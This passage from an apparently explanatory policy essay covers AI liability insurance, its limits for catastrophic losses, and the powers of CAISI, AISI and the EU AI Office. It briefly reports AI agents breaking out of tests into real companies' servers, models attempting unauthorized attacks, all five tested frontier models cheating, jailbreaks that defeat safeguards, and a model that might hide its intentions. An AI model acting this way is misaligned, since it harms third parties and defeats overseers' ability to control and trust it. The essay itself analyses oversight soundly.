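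Weil's main example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Almost every American state requires drivers to carry insurance for claims from people they injure. Insurers pay those claims, so they fund the institute to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. A pedestrian didn't choose the car and has no contract with its maker, but the driver's insurer may have to pay if the car hits someone. A buyer's own tests of an AI product don't give anyone a similar financial stake in the safety of strangers.

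Americans have millions of car crashes a year, so car insurers would soon notice in their claims if the institute's ratings were wrong. AI insurers would lack such a record. Weil replies that insurers have often covered new risks without one, including early satellite launches and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They only need a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. That is enough to create a market, but it doesn't show that the early prices were accurate, and an inaccurate price gives a developer the wrong incentive.

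The government's part would be fairly simple. It would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge any model. (It would still need some idea of how much damage a developer could do in order to choose the minimum.)

The scheme also depends heavily on liability law. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work unless developers can be held liable. If courts would never make the developer pay the hospital, the insurer would never have to pay either, so it would have no reason to care about the hospital. Hadfield and Freedman agree that insurers can't price AI risk until the law is clear about who is responsible. A safe harbor for developers would therefore undermine the case for insuring them.

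Licensed verifiers and insurers could still work together. Fortune (2026) published an argument that frontier AI is hard to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks, which independent verifiers could supply.

### Where the insurer's money runs out

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose one with $10 billion of capital covers a developer that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. But the insurer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 million a year, or 1% of society's.

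| Size of the possible loss, at a 1 in 1,000 chance a year | Society's expected loss | The insurer's expected loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million |

The insurer has as much reason as society to prevent losses of up to $10 billion, but no additional reason to prevent larger ones. A safety measure that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk of the trillion-dollar loss would save society $500 million a year on average but the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it. The insurer would still look like a good judge of risk in 999 years out of 1,000, because the loss wouldn't occur in those years.

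A developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes has the same problem. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Its developer would have no financial reason to care whether the system killed two million instead.

Weil, a leading advocate of insurance, accepts that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor when the risk is an unlikely catastrophe (a tail risk). COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private fund could pay for a disaster of that size. Weil therefore doesn't present insurance as a complete replacement for regulation, and would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

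### Proposed remedies for the largest losses

One remedy is to make all frontier developers pay for a catastrophe that any of them causes. Similarly, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operators of all licensed US nuclear reactors can be charged after an accident at any one of them. If six AI developers each promised up to $50 billion, $300 billion would be available for claims in addition to the insurer's $10 billion. In the trillion-dollar example, the expected annual loss to those liable would rise from $10 million to $310 million, which is less than a third of society's expected loss.

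Shared liability would also give developers a reason to worry about how safe one another's models are. A single dangerous competitor would cost each of the other five an expected $50 million a year. But they could do little to reduce that risk without a right to inspect the competitor, which would not want to show them its secrets.

Another remedy is a public backstop, in which the government pays part of the losses that private insurers can't cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act does this for terrorist attacks, with a limit of $100 billion a year on total payouts. A backstop helps victims, but it doesn't make anybody more careful if the government doesn't charge for it. The insurer in the example would still have only $10 million a year at stake, and taxpayers would bear more of the rest.

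Trout (2024) would therefore charge for the backstop by requiring developers of the largest models to join a government program that covered AI disasters, with higher fees for riskier developers. A developer could then lower its fee by reducing its risk of causing a catastrophe, much as it could with a private insurer. But to set the fees, the government would have to estimate how dangerous each developer was, which would take much of the same expertise that private insurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Trout also notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks, since they can't compensate anyone for the end of humanity.

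Weil's own remedy is punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss and which courts use to punish and deter. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that when an AI system causes a fairly small harm that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay for the risk it took.

The right damages for a near miss depend on how often near misses happen. In the trillion-dollar example, society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the developer has a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss each year, damages of $10 billion per near miss would make its expected payment equal that loss. A very rich developer could pay $10 billion. But if near misses happen only once in 500 years, the damages would have to be $500 billion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again.

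So the remedy works only for catastrophes that tend to follow smaller accidents. Weil concedes this in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that AI models cause smaller accidents first, but a model that concealed its intentions until it could do great damage might not cause any beforehand.

American courts would also struggle to award large enough punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards could go far beyond nine times the victim's compensation without violating the Constitution. If a near miss did $20 million of damage, nine times that would be $180 million, far short of $10 billion. A legislature might get around the limit by creating a large civil fine, but that would be public regulation. A developer that expected to pay billions for a near miss would also have a strong reason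 to hide it.

### What insurers cover now

Insurers already sell some cover for AI. According to Weil, Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbots' errors, and some cyber insurance now covers security failures and deepfake fraud caused by AI. These are mostly everyday business risks, which insurers can price from experience.

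Many insurers are also excluding AI risks from their ordinary policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general liability insurance, which covers injury and property damage, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Most clients haven't checked whether their policies still cover AI risks. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) likewise described an industry preparing to exclude them.

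Before these exclusions, a policy that didn't mention AI might have covered AI losses. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* suggests that such coverage may be ending. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects insurers and their customers to fight over what the new exclusions mean. For example, if an employee of our bank sends a customer a misleading letter that an AI agent drafted, the loss could count as the employee's mistake or as an AI loss.

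The exclusions could be a step toward a proper market for AI insurance, because insurers that take AI out of general policies can sell separate cover and make safety tests a condition of it. But the exclusions could also leave more victims with claims against companies that can't pay. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries instead that businesses without cover will hesitate to use AI, and proposes four government measures to help a market develop.

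Developers' own insurance also has gaps. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance also didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was about 700 times smaller than the loss in the trillion-dollar example.

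A law can require developers to buy insurance, but making insurers sell it is much harder. If none offered the minimum cover at any price, the government would have to stop the developer or waive the requirement. Weil thinks the system is working if developers slow down or change direction because they can't afford the premium. A government that wanted its country to lead in AI might well waive the requirement instead.

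## What public testing bodies and regulators add, and their limits

Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance would leave some hard technical judgments to the government, such as whether a verifier's tests work. Three public bodies already make judgments of this kind: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. They differ most in what they can do when a developer refuses to cooperate. CAISI and AISI, like METR, can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses.

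| | CAISI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over developers | None to compel | None to compel | Can demand documents and access, restrict a model's sale in the EU, and fine |
| Staff | A small team within a standards agency | More than 100 technical staff | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work on AI |
| Budget | Up to $10 million in 2024, under an earlier name | About £66 million a year | About €9 million in 2025 for outside technical help, apart from its own staff |
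| Access to unreleased models | By agreement | By agreement | By legal demand, though lawyers dispute how far this reaches before release |
| Publication | Selected results | Many results, including some that embarrass developers or AISI itself | Mainly rules and guidance |

These numbers are a rough guide, since the AI Office's staff include lawyers and economists and CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies. AISI is probably the strongest tester of the three. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and counts 10 other countries that have set up similar bodies.

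But AISI's skill does not give it authority. Suppose AISI, rather than a private evaluator, had found the phrase that switches off a model's filter ten days before release. It could tell the developer, and could probably warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer-security agency, but it could not delay the release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the gaps left by Britain's reliance on goodwill: a developer may decline to share a new model early or to report an incident, and nobody has to act if AISI and the developer disagree about how safe a model is.

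### Two OpenAI models in a simulated network

AISI's most striking result so far came on December 1, 2026, from tests of three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practicing attacks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat an earlier range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for the model to find, so a model had to discover a way in that the designers had not intended.

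| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

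Twelve successful attacks in a row are good evidence that a model can attack, though twelve runs without a successful attack would be very weak evidence that it is safe. If *p* is the chance of success in one run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*^12, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.78. So at the usual 95% confidence level, GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network at least about 78% of the time.

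However, the network was easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company could notice an intruder during 15 hours of activity. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right way to measure what a model can do for someone who has stolen it or got past its filter, but it means the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

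A private firm, Irregular, had also measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of its hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Both Irregular and AISI found a sharp improvement. But someone who read only Irregular's results might conclude that the hardest targets were still out of the model's reach, while someone who read only AISI's might conclude that hardly any network was. Neither test makes the other redundant, because Irregular's hardest suite uses real software and hardware, while AISI's range simulates a whole company.

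AISI's test also shows that a generous budget can reveal successes that a smaller one would miss. If the medians were typical, the successful runs cost only about $7,000 in model usage, so the main expense was five months of specialists' work. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes took more than 42 hours, and a tester who stopped each run after a day would have missed them. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI told developers and policymakers in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

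The result had little legal effect. The "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy includes any model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and AISI said its results supported that. Such verification is valuable because a developer might be tempted to understate a danger, or to exaggerate it for publicity. But OpenAI wrote the definition and decides what must happen when a model meets it.

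AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model about a week later. AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch, and the NCSC told organizations to reassess their defenses, which may have done more immediate good than any order to OpenAI. But AISI could not have required OpenAI to delay the launch until those organizations were ready, to keep its safeguards at a given strength, or to submit its next model. It also cannot require OpenAI's rivals to take the same test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models.

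### Secrets, independence and comparison

A government knows things about weapons and attacks that it will not tell a private tester. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described four AISI experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Any competent tester can count how often such tricks work. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot's answers would help a terrorist, because that depends on the steps at which people who try usually fail, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Governments do give some private contractors security clearances, so the claim in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can test for dangers to national security is a little too strong. But the government still decides who gets the knowledge, so a market in testing can't supply it alone.

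A public tester such as AISI also loses no fees by publishing bad news, because developers don't pay it. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attempted unauthorized attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Six weeks later, OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But one developer's cooperation doesn't prove that AISI is safe from retaliation. Like METR, it depends on developers to keep giving it access. Changing how AISI is funded can't remove that dependence, but a legal right of access would.

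A third advantage of public bodies is that they can compare models from different developers. A developer can test its own models thoroughly and still not know how its rivals' models behave, and a private evaluator may have promised its clients not to compare their models. AISI checked five frontier models for cheating and found that all of them cheated. CAISI compared American and Chinese models and reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's consent because the company publishes its models' weights. A private tester could have done the same, but no developer had an obvious reason to pay for it.

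### The United States: voluntary review with a hidden standard

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, and in August the administration completed a framework for reviewing frontier models, which is also voluntary.

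The framework's secrecy soon became controversial. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." ARI is campaigning to replace this arrangement with published rules, so its description is not neutral. If that description is accurate, the review is legally voluntary but works somewhat like a license.

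A developer might hesitate to defy a government that is also a large customer, particularly one that had already ordered its agencies to drop Anthropic's models. This kind of informal pressure can stop a dangerous release faster than a court could. But a developer that doesn't know the standard can't prepare to meet it, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because it could help someone make a pathogen or because they disliked the company.

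Each side of the argument over secrecy has a point about some of the information in a review. Publishing the exact questions in a test for biological weapons would help developers train their models to pass it and might help terrorists. Publishing who makes the decision, what level of risk is too high and whether a model passed would do much less harm. A government could keep the questions secret and publish the rest.

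A bill to make review mandatory stalled in the Senate on September 29, the day six AI executives signed the White House accord. The American government therefore still depends on agreements, the voluntary framework and whatever informal pressure it can apply. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would change that, but the House has not passed the act.

CAISI's future is also uncertain, because an administration that can reorganize it can presumably close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to write the center into law and authorize funding for it, which would give it some protection from the next change of policy. But making the center permanent would not automatically give it the power to demand a model from a developer, and the two are easy to confuse when politicians speak of strengthening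 CAISI.

### The European Union: real powers, disputed reach

The AI Office can already do much of what the Senate bill's supporters wanted. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which can include access to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the main rules or refusing access.

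Even so, a fine might not make a developer wait. Three percent of annual sales is about 11 days of sales. Suppose a developer earns all its revenue from one model and needs three weeks to fix the filter before launching a replacement that would double its sales. Waiting would cost it the equivalent of 21 days of current sales, so a developer that cared only about money would launch at once and pay the fine. An order to keep the model off the market would be harder to treat as a business expense, but it would apply only within the EU and might not stop the developer from using the model internally.

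The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that, as part of the AI Office's inquiries, the Commission had sent both companies requests for information about the breaches, including whether they had hit organizations based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

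*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and all the break-ins happened during tests. The exemption fits OpenAI's case particularly well, because the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype. It fits Anthropic's case slightly less well, because at least one of the models, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6, later became a product.

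One reply, which people familiar with the Commission's thinking gave to Bloomberg, is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The other reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did reach a real company's servers, but the Act seems to be referring to planned trials, such as trying out a diagnostic tool in a working hospital, and neither company planned for its agents to get out.

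The first reply seems stronger, but a court could reasonably reject both. The July attack also came a few weeks before the Commission could fine anyone, although the duties had applied for a year. If the companies win on the exemption, Europe's powers won't cover the kind of incident that Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act are meant to cover by explicitly including internal models.

The Commission could still learn something that voluntary investigation did not reveal. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how well the company's safeguards had worked and whether its repairs were adequate. The Commission can ask OpenAI both questions and can fine the company for incorrect answers. The public may not learn the answers soon, though, because regulators usually keep a company's replies confidential during an investigation.

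### Why public bodies fall short

Staff shortages are a real limit, and the one people mention most. AISI pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, yet it has recruited well, partly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Such experience helps AISI find faults, but it also brings the friendships and career prospects that make critics uneasy about METR. Public employment removes the fee but leaves those ties in place.

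Political direction is a greater danger for a public tester than for a private one, because a single decision can change everything it does. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the American government renamed its own institute and told it, among other things, to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. The American institute's report on DeepSeek may be accurate, and it included the figures, but given that task, people outside the United States could reasonably want someone else to repeat the tests. Donors can also steer a private evaluator, but they usually cannot redirect all of its rivals at the same time.

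Public regulators are also slow. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, the Commission asked for information in October, and a formal investigation may open in December or January. In that time a leading developer can release two or three new models. METR, which needed only OpenAI's consent, had investigators inside the company within about three weeks of the attack. METR could move faster partly because it could not punish anyone and so did not have to give OpenAI a full chance to defend itself. A regulator that can fine a company 3% of its sales has to move more carefully. It needs a separate, faster power for emergencies, subject to court review afterwards.

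ARI proposes letting senior officials halt a developer's work immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This requirement would also make the power harder to use for political ends, since officials would have three days to justify extending the order to a judge.

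Public bodies also depend on private companies in more ordinary ways. SpecterOps helped build the Zero Energy range, and the AI Office has sought outside contractors for much of its technical work. This is acceptable as long as the public body sets the questions, its officials can still tell good work from bad, and the contractor doesn't also work for the developers.

Jurisdiction limits even a well-staffed regulator. The Commons committee notes that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the direct reach of British law. Britain could ban the sale of unexamined models, but its market is small enough that some developers might leave. Chinese models with published weights are the hardest case. AISI can test them without permission, but no British order could recall them because anyone can copy the weights.

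### Who should test what

Because public testers are in short supply, one option is to have private firms run most tests and reserve the most dangerous or secret ones for the government. Checking whether a bank's AI agent refunds the wrong fees requires no state secrets. Thousands of companies will need similar checks, and money lost through a mistake can be repaid. By contrast, testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires knowledge that the government would rather not share. Only a few models need this test, and wrongly passing one could cause irreversible harm.

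Hacking falls in between. Private firms are skilled at it, often more so than governments, but the NCSC knows about attacks that it can't discuss. AISI's approach to Zero Energy might suit such tests. A private firm helped build the network, and public bodies reviewed the design and judged the result.

ARI instead divides the work by type of judgment. The government could let accredited private verifiers check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but ARI would never delegate the decision about whether the framework is good enough, which it considers a question of public policy. On this view, a private firm can count the 60 requests for help with network intrusion that a model fulfils, but the government must decide whether 60 is too many. The two ways of dividing the work are compatible, because a government could keep every judgment of adequacy and also carry out the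 most secret tests itself.

ARI would hand over the work in three phases:

1. At first, government examiners would do everything, because ARI thinks no healthy market in verification exists yet.
2. Once the government had certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a particular risk, such as hacking, each developer would face two examinations on it, one by the government and one by a verifier that the developer chose.
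3. Later, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations.

In the last phase, if verifiers chosen by developers keep giving better marks than those assigned by the government, the difference is a sign of leniency, much as independent engineers' readings exposed the auditors in Gujarat. ARI would also route all fees through a regulator-run fund, limit how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer, and rotate both private and government examiners. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, ARI's proposal would let injured people sue verifiers for carelessness once the government had relied on their work.

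The government would keep doing some of the examinations for every type of risk, including the routine ones. This would keep its examiners skilled enough to repeat a verifier's test instead of taking its word, though it may look like a waste of scarce experts.

ARI expects the government to run short of capacity before it runs short of competence. A rough calculation supports the concern about capacity. If six developers each released six models a year, and examiners tested every model for each of ARI's five types of risk, they would conduct 180 examinations a year. If the government kept only the weapons and hacking tests, it would still have 72, a lot for organizations that can spend five months preparing one test. It is more doubtful that competence would hold out longer than capacity, at least in the United States, where a government that took on all 180 in the first phase would need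 far more of the kind of people AI companies pay best. If it couldn't hire them, it would have to delay releases, skip examinations or let private verifiers in before it could supervise them.
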